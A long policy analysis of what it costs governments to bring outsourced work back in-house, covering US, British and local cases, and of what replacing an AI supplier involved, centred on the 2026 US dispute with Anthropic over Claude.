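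By the end of March 2026, the department had cancelled $249 million of the money committed to the 438 contracts but had added $157 million for settlements and continuing work. The net reduction was $92 million, less than 1% of the advertised figure. The saving could be larger, because the department may also have avoided orders it would have placed later.

The category closest to consulting was professional services, which includes programme management, policy review and evaluation. The department had committed $565 million to 123 of these contracts. It ended them, and the net reduction afterwards was only about $4.8 million. Cancelling a contract late recovers little money, because the government has already paid for most of the work.

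In some cases the department no longer needed the work, so no employee had to learn it. For example, US Customs and Border Protection ended a contract for staff who processed arriving migrants in Del Rio, Texas, because fewer people were arriving and the facilities there had closed.

Before cancelling contracts, the department sorted more than 17,000 of them by how essential they were to its mission. That is a sensible way to decide what to cut, but it doesn't show whether the department's own staff could take over the work that was still necessary. Meanwhile, some of its programmes for buying ships, technology and other equipment lost as much as 20% of their staff, and in October 2025 it dissolved an office that oversaw such purchases, according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026). The department therefore became less able to do some of the work itself and to supervise the suppliers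 it still used.

A government that ends a consulting contract can recover the capability only if it has people who can learn the work before the consultants leave. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) usually allows three to six months for consultants to pass on their knowledge to the employees replacing them. Of the 36 staffing actions it planned for 2025–26, it had completed 16 by December 2025 and had another 12 in progress. A new employee can learn how a particular computer system works during a handover like this, but a policy analyst will need longer, because it can take years to find out whether a forecast was right.

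## How often do governments take functions back, and does it save money?

Surveys covering thousands of services are a better guide than famous cases to how often governments take functions back, although the surveys contain little about what it costs. HMRC's exit from Aspire and the return of probation are well documented because national auditors tend to investigate large or troubled projects, and not, for example, a town that takes back its vehicle towing without difficulty. The famous cases alone would therefore give the impression that governments rarely take functions back and usually regret it.

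### Reversals in American cities and counties

Every five years since 1982, the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for local government managers, has asked American local governments who provides each of 65 to 70 services, such as street repair, child care and sewage treatment. *Lessons Learned from ICMA's Alternative Service Delivery Surveys* (Warner, 2017) calls the results the most comprehensive data on local services in the world.

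Mildred Warner, a professor of city planning at Cornell University, and her colleague Amir Hefetz counted reversals by comparing the answers of governments that had responded to two of the surveys in a row. If a city reported using a contractor for street repair in one survey and its own staff in the next, they counted one service as brought back. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all the services they compared.

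| Period | Brought back | Newly contracted out | Unchanged | Brought back, as a share of services contracted out at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1997 | 11% | 18% | 71% | About 29% |
| 1997–2002 | 18% | 12% | 71% | About 40% |
| 2007–2012 | 10% | 11% | 79% | About 25% |

*Insourcing and outsourcing* (Warner and Hefetz, 2012) found that from 2002 to 2007, governments brought back about as many services as they newly contracted out.

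The last column is the most useful for judging lock-in, because a government can only take back what it has handed over. In 2007 outside providers ran about 40% of the services, and five years later governments had taken back a quarter of those. At that rate, a government has roughly a one in 18 chance of taking back a contracted service each year.

The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because the comparison would record a change that never happened if a different official filled in the second form and described the same arrangement differently. Some of the outside providers were neighbouring local governments, and governments ended contracts with private companies about twice as often as contracts with each other.

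The wave of reversals around 2000 did not last. The share of services that governments ran entirely with their own employees rose from 50% in 1997 to 59% in 2002, then fell back to 50% by 2012.

Water is an exception to the idea that a buyer with no other supplier is stuck. American local governments had, on average, fewer than one alternative supplier for water distribution, according to Warner's *Water Privatization Does Not Yield Cost Savings*, yet between 2002 and 2007 they took back almost half of the water distribution they had contracted out. (Warner writes that only ten percent of these contracts were stable, but her table puts the figure at about half. The ten percent is a share of all the governments surveyed, most of which had never contracted the work out.) A city with no other supplier can still use its own staff, and experienced people are not hard to find because most of its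 neighbours run their own water systems.

### Why governments take services back

When ICMA asked governments why they had brought services back, 61% mentioned poor quality and 52% said the contract had not saved enough money. About a third said public provision had improved, and only 17% gave political reasons. The three main reasons were in the same order in the 2012 survey. Warner (2024) concludes in *Pragmatic Municipalism* that American governments experiment with contractors and return to public provision when the contractors disappoint them.

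City managers may prefer to describe their decisions as practical, so the survey could understate the role of politics. Desmaris and Van de Velde (2025) interviewed French officials about bringing bus networks back under public management and found that political motives dominated economic ones. But *Extent and dynamics of the remunicipalisation of public services*, an overview by Albalate, Bel and Reeves of research from several countries, finds that politics usually has only a mild influence.

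### A wave that peaked in 2016

Albalate and colleagues also counted 1,052 cases worldwide since 2000 in which local governments had taken back, or decided to take back, a service from a private operator. About a third involved water, and most of the 208 energy cases were in Germany. The annual number rose from six in 2000 to 105 in 2016, then fell to eight in 2023. Late reporting may explain part of the fall, but the number had already been declining for years. Albalate and colleagues think that taking services back was "more of a hype than a trend", and they attribute much of the rise to the financial crisis, which strained suppliers and weakened faith in private solutions.

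Their total comes from a database that relies on organisations around the world to report cases, so it misses many. It also cannot be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many services private operators were running.

Data on English waste collection allow a rough estimate of how often councils take a service back. Sasse and colleagues found that, of more than 300 councils that collect waste, 22 took the service back between 2012–13 and 2018–19, while 19 moved it out of house. In a 2019 survey, 73% of council officers and elected members said that their council had brought some service back or was doing so. The two findings are compatible because a council runs dozens of services, and taking back any one of them is enough for a yes in the survey.

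Gradus, Dijkgraaf and Budding (2025) followed waste collection in most Dutch municipalities from 1998 to 2018. They found that 44% of changes in provider were towards in-house collection, and such changes became relatively more common in the later years.

### Are private providers cheaper?

*Is private production of public services cheaper than public production?* (Bel, Fageda and Warner, 2010) found no systematic evidence that private production of water distribution and waste collection cost less. If contractors did the same work for less, taking it back would usually cost money. The paper used meta-regression on all the econometric studies Bel, Fageda and Warner could find. This method treats each study's result as a data point and looks for features of the studies, such as their date or country, that explain why the results differ.

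Of the 17 water studies, 11 found no difference in cost. The few that found private companies cheaper were all American and dated from the 1970s and 1980s, which fits the British experience of early savings that later faded. Studies that found savings also seem more likely to have been published, so the published average probably overstates how much private companies save.

Outsourcing does better in some other reviews. *Is Contracting out of Public Services still the Great Panacea?* covers 49 studies published between 2000 and 2014 and reports savings that shrank over time but were much larger in technical services than in social ones. Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson (2019), in *Outsourcing Public Services*, arranged services by how hard it is to write a good contract for them and judged the outcomes of outsourcing rather favourable. The results of outsourcing therefore depend heavily on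 the type of service, as Hart and colleagues' model predicts.

If running costs are the same on average, a typical reversal never recovers its one-off cost, although the government may get a better service.

But councils choose to take back the services that have disappointed them, often because the price is too high or the work is poor. The average reversal may therefore save more than these studies imply, and a council with a satisfactory contract should not expect to save as much.

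### What happened to costs afterwards

In 2020, Sasse and colleagues looked for rigorous studies that compared a service's cost and quality before and after insourcing, and found none. They also found no studies that properly checked whether forecast savings were achieved. Most of the savings that public bodies cite are forecasts or rough estimates.

Little has changed since. Albalate and colleagues describe three studies of results:

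- Stiel (2023) found that German energy services were no less productive after returning to public hands.
- Porcher (2012) compared French water prices in places that took the service back and places that made no change, and found no systematic difference.
- Albalate and four co-authors (2024) found that Spanish water prices rose less after a return to public management than after privatisation. The whole difference came from a few privatisations where prices had previously been abnormally low.

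Two of the three studies measured prices, which are weak evidence about costs because a council can hold prices down by subsidising the service. Still, they suggest that returning a utility to public management isn't usually disastrous.

Individual councils report better results. Islington, in London, says it has saved a net £14 million, or 3.5%, by insourcing £400 million of services since 2010. In neighbouring Hackney, the average wait for a decision on housing benefit fell from 117 days under a contractor to 13 in 2017–18. Another council found that its road crews filled 55% more pothole area per hour after the work came in-house.

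These examples have the opposite bias to the famous failures, because officials are keener to talk about projects that went well. Some of Sasse and colleagues' interviewees also doubted that savings would last, since early estimates often leave out some later pension and insurance costs. Many councils could not check whether they had saved money, because an in-house service draws on staff and budgets in several departments. Several expected costs to rise and went ahead anyway. They were willing to pay 1% or 2% more for better quality or more control, if that was all outsourcing saved.

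### How the driver licensing agency left its IT contract

The best-measured success is at the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which keeps Britain's records of drivers and vehicles. Outside companies had run its IT for more than 20 years. Its last big contract, with IBM, Fujitsu and Concentrix, cost £1.6 billion over 13 years, according to Computer Weekly's *DVLA brings IT back in-house after decades of outsourcing*. That is about £123 million a year, less than a fifth of what HMRC was paying for Aspire.

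In 2013 Iain Patterson, who had joined DVLA on loan from the government's central digital team, began to work out what the contract covered. DVLA had to get all its IT work and IT staff through it. The agency and its suppliers treated each new request as a change to the contract, which made the contract more complicated and harder to leave, according to Government Digital Service's *It's all about people* (2015).

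DVLA chose to leave the contract when it ended rather than renew it on similar terms. It first had to persuade ministers and officials in London, who seriously doubted that it could run its own IT. Sasse and colleagues report that this took about a year. Meanwhile, DVLA's own teams were building some new online services, which gave them practice before DVLA took over the rest.

The two-year project ended on 12 September 2015. Foster, a journalist at Civil Service World, reported that 302 people moved from the suppliers into the civil service. This brought DVLA's IT staff to more than 630, so about half of them had come from the suppliers. DVLA (2016) said in its annual report that the move had caused no inconvenience to customers or staff. This is the agency's own assessment, but a serious failure in driving licences or vehicle tax would have been hard to hide.

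DVLA had forecast savings of about £22.5 million a year, plus £70 million from not tendering the contract again (DVLA, *Taking control of our future*, 2015). The annual savings would be about 18% of what the contract had cost.

The measured fall in spending was much larger. Between 2013–14 and 2015–16, DVLA's net operating expenditure fell by £78 million, or 19%, even though staff costs rose by 13%, or nearly £12 million. Sasse and colleagues attribute most of the savings to lower spending on IT contractors.

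Leaving the contract probably doesn't account for the whole fall. The contract ended almost halfway through 2015–16, so most of the two-year period came before the exit was complete. The fall was also more than three times the annual saving DVLA had forecast. Public Finance's *IfG urges May to back digital services to unlock £2bn savings* (2016) attributes the fall to making it easier for people to update their records online. The two explanations overlap, since DVLA's own teams built some of the online services. But an agency that left its IT contract without moving services online should expect to save less.

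A comparison at DVLA better isolates the effect of the contract. A supplier quoted the agency £26 million for two services, and the agency then built those two and two more itself for less than £5 million in total. The quote may have included allowances for risk that the in-house figure left out, and DVLA might have negotiated it down, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless the quoted price was very high. A supplier can ask for that much when all work has to go through its contract.

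The savings seem to have lasted at least a few years. DVLA (2018) reported that its IT operating costs were 40% lower than before it brought the work in-house. It also said that changes now cost less than ever, so it could make more of them. DVLA had expected this second benefit from the start. The Institute for Government's *Making a success of digital government* (2016) quotes Patterson as saying "you can't transform what you don't control". That is a little too strong, because HMRC improved its systems a great deal under Aspire, but DVLA did find its systems much cheaper to change when its own staff ran them.

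DVLA had several advantages that HMRC lacked. Its contract was far smaller, and it did not collect most of the country's taxes. It also waited for its contract to end, so it did not have to negotiate an early exit as HMRC did. DVLA's chief executive, Oliver Morley, had always run his own IT in earlier jobs, so he saw the plan as normal.

### Hiring contractors one by one

Some reversals need no new system. The US Department of Defense brought about 17,000 jobs in-house in 2010, according to *Insourcing* (Chatterjee, 2012), a paper for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that supported the policy. The department converted about half of them purely to save money, including most of the 4,732 Air Force jobs. This is better evidence that it expected savings than that it achieved them.

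Chatterjee also describes an IT division of US Customs and Border Protection that made 200 contractors into federal employees and estimated that this saved $27 million in a year, or $135,000 per person. The estimate is plausible given what contractors charged. Contract accountants, for instance, billed the federal government nearly $300,000 a year, while accountants it employed cost about $119,000. Part of the difference pays for management and overheads, some of which the government has to provide itself once it hires them.

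In cases like these, the supplier provided little except staff, who could move to the government. They often keep doing the same work in the same office, so the government has almost nothing to rebuild and little to learn, and it stops paying the company's profit and overheads.

The federal government has also saved money while keeping most of the work in-house. Between 2003 and 2007, agencies ran 1,375 competitions between their own employees and private companies. They reported savings of $1.88 billion, even though federal employees won 83% of the jobs at stake. Some in-house teams won by reorganising their work. Much of the benefit credited to outsourcing may therefore come from the threat of it, and a government that takes a service back permanently can lose that pressure. Sasse and colleagues recommend that public bodies keep comparing the cost of an insourced service with what other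 organisations charge.

### What makes a reversal cheap or expensive

How much a government saves by taking a function back depends heavily on what the contractor was charging. DVLA could afford a difficult two-year project because its supplier was charging far more than the work cost. A council whose contractor charges a fair price has little to gain, even if the move goes smoothly. High prices are more likely where competition is weak. In 2018, 23% of British public sector contracts had only one bidder, up from 15% in 2016, though a rise in small contracts explains part of the increase.

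What the supplier provides besides labour also matters. A government can hire a contractor's staff, but it may not be able to buy the platform they work on, as HMRC found with the self-assessment system that Fujitsu still runs. Standard equipment such as refuse lorries is easier to replace, although Sasse and colleagues heard that delivery often takes longer than councils expect.

Even when staff transfer, the government may not get the best people. Some suppliers move their strongest staff to other contracts just before the handover, and senior managers often choose not to transfer. One council relied heavily on a manager it had hired from the private waste industry, who knew the work well enough to make decisions confidently. Another could not recruit anyone to run its housing repairs and used a temporary manager for six months.

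Time is part of that second problem. One council that used a six-month break clause to end its housing repairs contract had made few preparations, and it made poor decisions in a hurry with less bargaining power. The Ministry of Justice also paid heavily to end its probation contracts early, whereas DVLA took two years and finished when its contract ended.

Governments also pay more when they don't know what they are taking back. After insourcing its cleaning, one council discovered that the cleaners had been pushing a broken vacuum cleaner around for two hours every morning, under a contract that required vacuuming but not repairs to the machine. Another took over housing maintenance without knowing how many hours a week its new staff were contracted to work. Such surprises cost little in cleaning, but not knowing how long tasks took left the probation service thousands of staff short.

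Warner and Hefetz suggest that governments are better off splitting a service between their own staff and a contractor. The government can then learn from its in-house team what the work should cost, and can expand that team if the contractor fails. In the 2012 survey, American local governments ran about 17% of services this way. A council that Sasse and colleagues interviewed did something similar, taking back routine upgrades to its housing before it tried the harder emergency repairs.

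Some costs remain however well the government manages the change. One English council wanted to bring its waste collection fully in-house, but chose to set up its own company instead after finding that the in-house option would cost £800,000 a year more. About £500,000 of that was for better pensions, and the rest was for overtime, because council contracts were for 36 hours a week and the contractor's were for 40. If the old contract was cheap mainly because the contractor paid people less, a government that restores their pay and pensions has to find the savings somewhere else.

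## What has removing an AI supplier from government involved so far?

In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and gave the military six months to replace it. Governments have used AI for much less time than they have used contractors, and this is the best evidence so far on what removing an AI supplier involves. However, agencies mostly switched to other AI models and seldom gave the work back to people.

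### How much work governments give to AI

Official figures are a poor guide to how much work AI does, because they count projects, and one project can be a small trial or a tool for a whole department. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found 1,110 uses of AI at 11 US agencies in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Uses of generative AI, which writes text and code, rose from 32 to 282.

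Many of these tools help a person who still does the job. For example, they summarise meetings for probation officers and draft code for programmers. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that one US defence official refuses to look at staff work unless someone has run it through AI at least once.

Using AI to process cases goes further, because the result takes effect unless somebody stops it. When Canada's federal pay centre uses AI to process a request, for example, a mistake can change an employee's pay.

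The US military's use of Claude fell between the two. Claude searched large datasets, wrote software and helped plan operations. It was also part of a system for choosing targets, but it could not fire a weapon.

### A dispute over two forbidden uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to Air Force Times (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

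On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might be sabotaged. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

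Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, but gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The department later narrowed the ban to cover only work on defence contracts.

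The government argued that a supplier must not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. It grew more worried after US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026 and Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, feared that Claude might refuse to work in the next operation and saw that the Pentagon had no alternative to it (Fortune (2026)). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

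Anthropic replied that its limits existed only in the contract, and that it could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter or switch off a model once it was installed. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it feared that AI would allow kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

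In court, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company could tamper with a future version of Claude. This is a better argument, because a department that wants to keep up with AI has to accept new versions, and its tests might miss a deliberate flaw. But the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other models of its kind, whose makers could tamper with them in the same way. Its case therefore depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular.

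### Two courts and two laws

The government had used two different laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the two labels in separate courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the label under the older law. Her final ruling on 27 August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government in public. It also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand and misused the older law, which Congress had written with hostile saboteurs in mind.

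Lin relied partly on what officials did after calling Anthropic a threat. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as hostile in a memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin left the Department of Defense free to choose other suppliers, provided it did so lawfully.

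On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stopped doing what the government needed, whatever their motive. It said the government did not have to keep using an old version of Claude to be safe from changes in the next one. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI.

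The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a company that openly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

This reverses the usual problem with incumbents. Capgemini could press HMRC for concessions because HMRC could not do without it for long. Here, the government could threaten a supplier with losing much more than one contract. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood in full, would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. A government that uses such threats may get better terms now, but later suppliers may charge more for the risk or stay away. According to an October article by Vincent, former officials who want the court to reconsider warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

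On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling stops most of the other agencies that cut off Anthropic from enforcing the President's ban.

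### How fast agencies switched Claude off

Civilian agencies acted within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of the President's order, and the General Services Administration (GSA) removed Anthropic's models from a platform that other agencies used. Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and a few days later told its staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. Agencies could move this quickly mainly because many of their staff used Claude as a general assistant and could still do their jobs without it.

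The military had built Claude into other software, so its deadline slipped. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the changes through a series of memos:

| Order | Date | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | 27 February | 27 August |
| First memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer | 6 March | 2 September |
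| Second memo | 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors | 9 July | 1 September |

The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. The Pentagon issued it a week after Lin's temporary ruling, which may explain the change.

Much of the time went on passing the order down. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. The research laboratory formally notified contractors when 98 of the 180 days had passed, although some had heard earlier. Contractors had until 1 August to find every use of Anthropic's products, which was difficult because their software suppliers might use Claude without saying so.

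A unit could ask to keep Claude beyond the deadline, but only for work that directly supported national security operations and had no workable alternative. It had to submit a plan for managing the risk, and only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could approve it, according to CBS News. The memo allowed exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). It is unclear how many units applied.

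### What replacing it involved

The most important system to change was Maven, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Its developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build some of its prompts (written instructions for the model) and its automated sequences of tasks. Palantir had to connect another model and rebuild parts of the software. In mid-March, while US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting the transition would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

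Replacement systems also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that this could take 12 to 18 months. Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built to sift data. Users had to learn a new model's weaknesses, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, as Scientific American points out.

Some staff kept building with Claude, or replaced it as slowly as they could, because they thought it was better than the alternatives or expected the two sides to settle. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same. Delaying was reasonable for each of them, since a deal or a court ruling could have made the work of replacing Claude pointless, but it left less time for that work if neither came.

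The move still went faster than Saunders's estimate. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that Maven had moved months earlier. He had an incentive to present the change as a success, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. But unless he was badly wrong about Maven, the Pentagon replaced the model in one of its most important systems in about six months or less.

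Rapid progress in AI probably helped. In March a contractor called Claude the best model and complained that Grok, made by xAI, gave inconsistent answers. By September, Michael said, people using Maven much preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok faster than both. Even if he exaggerated, six months is long enough for a rival to catch up with last year's best model. A department that changes models may therefore get a better one, which would offset part of the cost. This seldom happened when governments changed the supplier of an old tax system.

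Another official was less impressed, and told Vincent that a job that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the restrictions in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. Those restrictions would slow people down whichever model they used.

Contractors had to check their own products too. Trade associations told the California court that members had lost contracts, and that some would have to redesign what they sold to the government. They also did not know what to do about work Claude had already helped produce. A program that Claude wrote in 2025 still runs after the company cancels its Claude account, and removing it could mean rewriting code that works. Nobody seems to have published the total cost to the government and its contractors.

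### What the episode measures

The Pentagon has roughly measured how long it takes to replace one AI model with another. Conditions were favorable because several companies sold models of similar ability, the people who used Claude stayed in their jobs, and Anthropic was willing to keep supplying it during the transition. Michael has since called relying on a single model a mistake, whichever company made it, and the department now uses several.

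There is much less evidence about giving the work back to people. In March, a defence official said staff had gone back to searching some large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel. They could do this partly because the military had used Claude for only about two years, so many of them had done the job without it. The official considered the change wasteful, but the work continued. An agency that had used AI for ten years and hired nobody to do the work in that time would have fewer people who knew how to do it.

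### Would Chinese models take years to remove?

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned in a report that Chinese open-weight AI models would take years to remove from American companies that adopt them. Companies can download these models and run them on their own computers. American companies are adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen consider this adoption a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

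If Michael's figures are right, a single organisation that knows where it uses the models seems unlikely to need years to replace them. It could also keep running its downloaded copy while it tested a replacement, because the developer cannot disable that copy.

Finding open-weight models could take much longer. The Air Force laboratory's contractors faced a complicated search even though Anthropic's customers have accounts and contracts. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model may have neither. A company can also train the model further, rename it and sell it inside another product, so the final customer may not know where it came from. Searching thousands of companies for such models could well take years.

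The chairmen's examples are private businesses, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, so they are weak evidence that government depends on Chinese models. Cursor is the most relevant of the three because, if a contractor's programmers use it, a Chinese model may help write government software even though no agency chose one. Banning the models from new federal work would be cheap while few contractors use them. A ban would not settle whether code the models have already written must also be removed, a question Anthropic's customers could not answer either.

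### One-dollar contracts

AI companies have also offered the US government unusually low introductory prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that OpenAI would supply a business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents for 18 months.

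No company could cover its costs at these prices, so each presumably hoped to gain something later, perhaps paid work elsewhere in government, a better reputation, or customers who would find it hard to leave. The last of these would fit the familiar pattern in which a supplier bids low and raises its price once the buyer depends on it.

That pattern has not visibly appeared, but there has been little time for it. The President's order interrupted Anthropic's offer after about six months, and xAI's runs until March 2027. OpenAI's first year ended in August 2026, and no renewal price seems to be public. A higher price would not prove lock-in, because any normal price is far above $1. A better test is whether the government pays more than a new customer of the same size.

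The supplier of a general assistant should have little room to charge more than its rivals. Suppose 10,000 officials use one, a rival would charge $240 a person each year, and learning the rival's product would take $200 worth of each person's time. Over three years, the current supplier could charge about 30% more than the rival before the agency would save money by switching. But if the rival offered its first year for $1, the agency would save $2.4 million that year, more than the $2 million cost of switching. Cheap introductory offers can therefore help an agency leave a supplier, as long as companies keep making them and the agency's first contract doesn't lock it in.

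Software like Maven gives a supplier more room to raise its price, because changing the model means rebuilding and testing the parts that depend on it. The $1 offers could still create the same dependence. If an agency's staff spend the discounted year building agents and automated tasks around one company's model, the assistant could then take months to replace.

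## Which costs of reversal carry over to AI, and which do not?

The cost of reversal depends mostly on what replaces the AI. The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because other companies sold models that did much the same work. But a tax authority that wanted to replace its AI with people could not get 1,000 experienced tax officials from a competing company.

### Three kinds of reversal

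An agency can switch to an AI model from another company. It can run a model that the state controls, most likely an open-weight model on government computers. Or it can return the work to people.

An agency that changes supplier still depends on an outside company. If it runs its own model, it at least controls how the model is run. Software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis points out in his essay *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (spinellis.gr) that organisations using someone else's model are exposed to silent changes in its behaviour, price and availability. A downloaded model stays the same until the agency replaces it. But an agency can run its own model and still employ nobody who can tell a good decision from a bad one. To recover that expertise, it needs people who do at least some of the work themselves.

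The alternatives also limit what a supplier can charge. Suppose an agency uses AI for claims that 1,000 caseworkers used to handle. The figures below are invented, and the last column spreads the one-off cost over ten years at a discount rate of 3.5%.

| What would replace the AI | Running cost per year | One-off cost of the change | Annual price above which leaving saves money |
|---|---|---|---|
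| A rival company's model | £5m | £10m | £6.2m |
| A model the state runs | £8m | £15m | £9.8m |
| 1,000 caseworkers | £50m | £60m | £57.2m |

While a good rival exists, the supplier can't charge much more than £6 million. If the rivals disappeared or raised their prices too, the option of switching to a state-run model would still keep the price below £10 million, even if the agency never used it. Without either, the supplier could charge over £50 million before caseworkers became the cheaper choice. In ordinary outsourcing, a contractor and an in-house team often cost about the same, so the threat of taking the work back limits the price. If AI is far cheaper than people, the threat of giving the work back to them does very little to limit what the supplier can charge.

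A government might also leave for reasons other than price. A court might rule that a person has to make certain decisions, or officials might find that every available model makes the same mistake. In either case, the government would need caseworkers rather than another model.

### How each cost changes

The table compares each kind of reversal with taking a similar function back from an ordinary contractor. The entries are rough judgements, because no government has yet published the full cost of any of the three.

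| Cost | Changing AI supplier | Running a state-controlled model | Returning the work to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit payments | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Rebuilding | Lower | Similar | Higher |
| Double running | Lower | Lower | Lower, if the AI can keep working |
| Lost service | Probably lower | Depends on the model | Higher |
| Concessions | Lower, while rivals exist | Lower | Higher, if retraining takes years |

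Exit payments should fall because an agency that pays for AI by use can stop using it, and has no data centre or desktop computers to buy back. But a long contract can still require exit payments. The supplier may also own the instructions, automated tasks and records that the agency has built around the model.

The cost of rebuilding changes the most, falling in some cases and rising in others. AI has made it much cheaper to rewrite software, as the Bun and Copilot projects showed, and it can document an old system and write tests for the new one. An agency that wants to replace one AI tool with another can use AI for much of the work. But an agency that wants people to do the work has no supplier's team to take over, which is how DVLA got about half of its new IT staff. An AI company employs people who know how to build models, and few of them will know how to assess a claim for housing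 benefit. Spinellis adds that employees pick up institutional knowledge and may grow into jobs the organisation needs later, which an AI agent does not normally do.

An AI system can keep a fuller record of its work than most contractors do, and new staff could study its past decisions. But some evidence suggests that a record isn't enough. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small game as a website. Some used an AI agent that edited the code for them, while the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent summarised its edits, and students could accept or reject each one. The students who used the agent still scored much lower on questions about their own code than those who had written the code themselves.

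The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better than the others because they started with better code, but after adjustment for that head start, they did worse. A government taking work back from AI might likewise inherit a good system that it understands poorly.

Double running may be the cost that AI reduces most. An agency can put the same cases through two models and compare the results for little more than the price of the second model. It could also keep using the AI while training new caseworkers, whereas Canada's old payroll system needed hundreds of advisers to keep it going. But the agency would lose this advantage if a court had banned the AI or the supplier had withdrawn it.

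The worst cost of returning work from AI to people appears to be lost service. A claimant who is used to a decision within minutes may have to wait weeks, and the decision may be no better. Losing the AI probably affects the least experienced staff most. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which the lowest-rated fifth of customer service staff gained the most from an AI assistant. An agency that hires less experienced people because AI makes up for their weaknesses will struggle more when it takes the AI away. The best staff at Alibaba would be less affected by losing the assistant, since some of their responses became slower when they used it.

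The concessions an agency makes to its old supplier depend on how long it still needs that supplier. Competition protects an agency that can switch models in six months. An agency that needs the AI to keep working during the five years it takes to train caseworkers is in much the same position as HMRC was with Capgemini.

Many agencies may also depend on the same few companies. An American city that takes back its water supply can hire experienced people from neighbouring cities. If every city automated the same job at about the same time, there would be no experienced people to hire. A fault in one widely used model could leave dozens of agencies looking for a replacement in the same week. They could at least share the cost of testing the replacement, which agencies that each use a different contractor cannot do.

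### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

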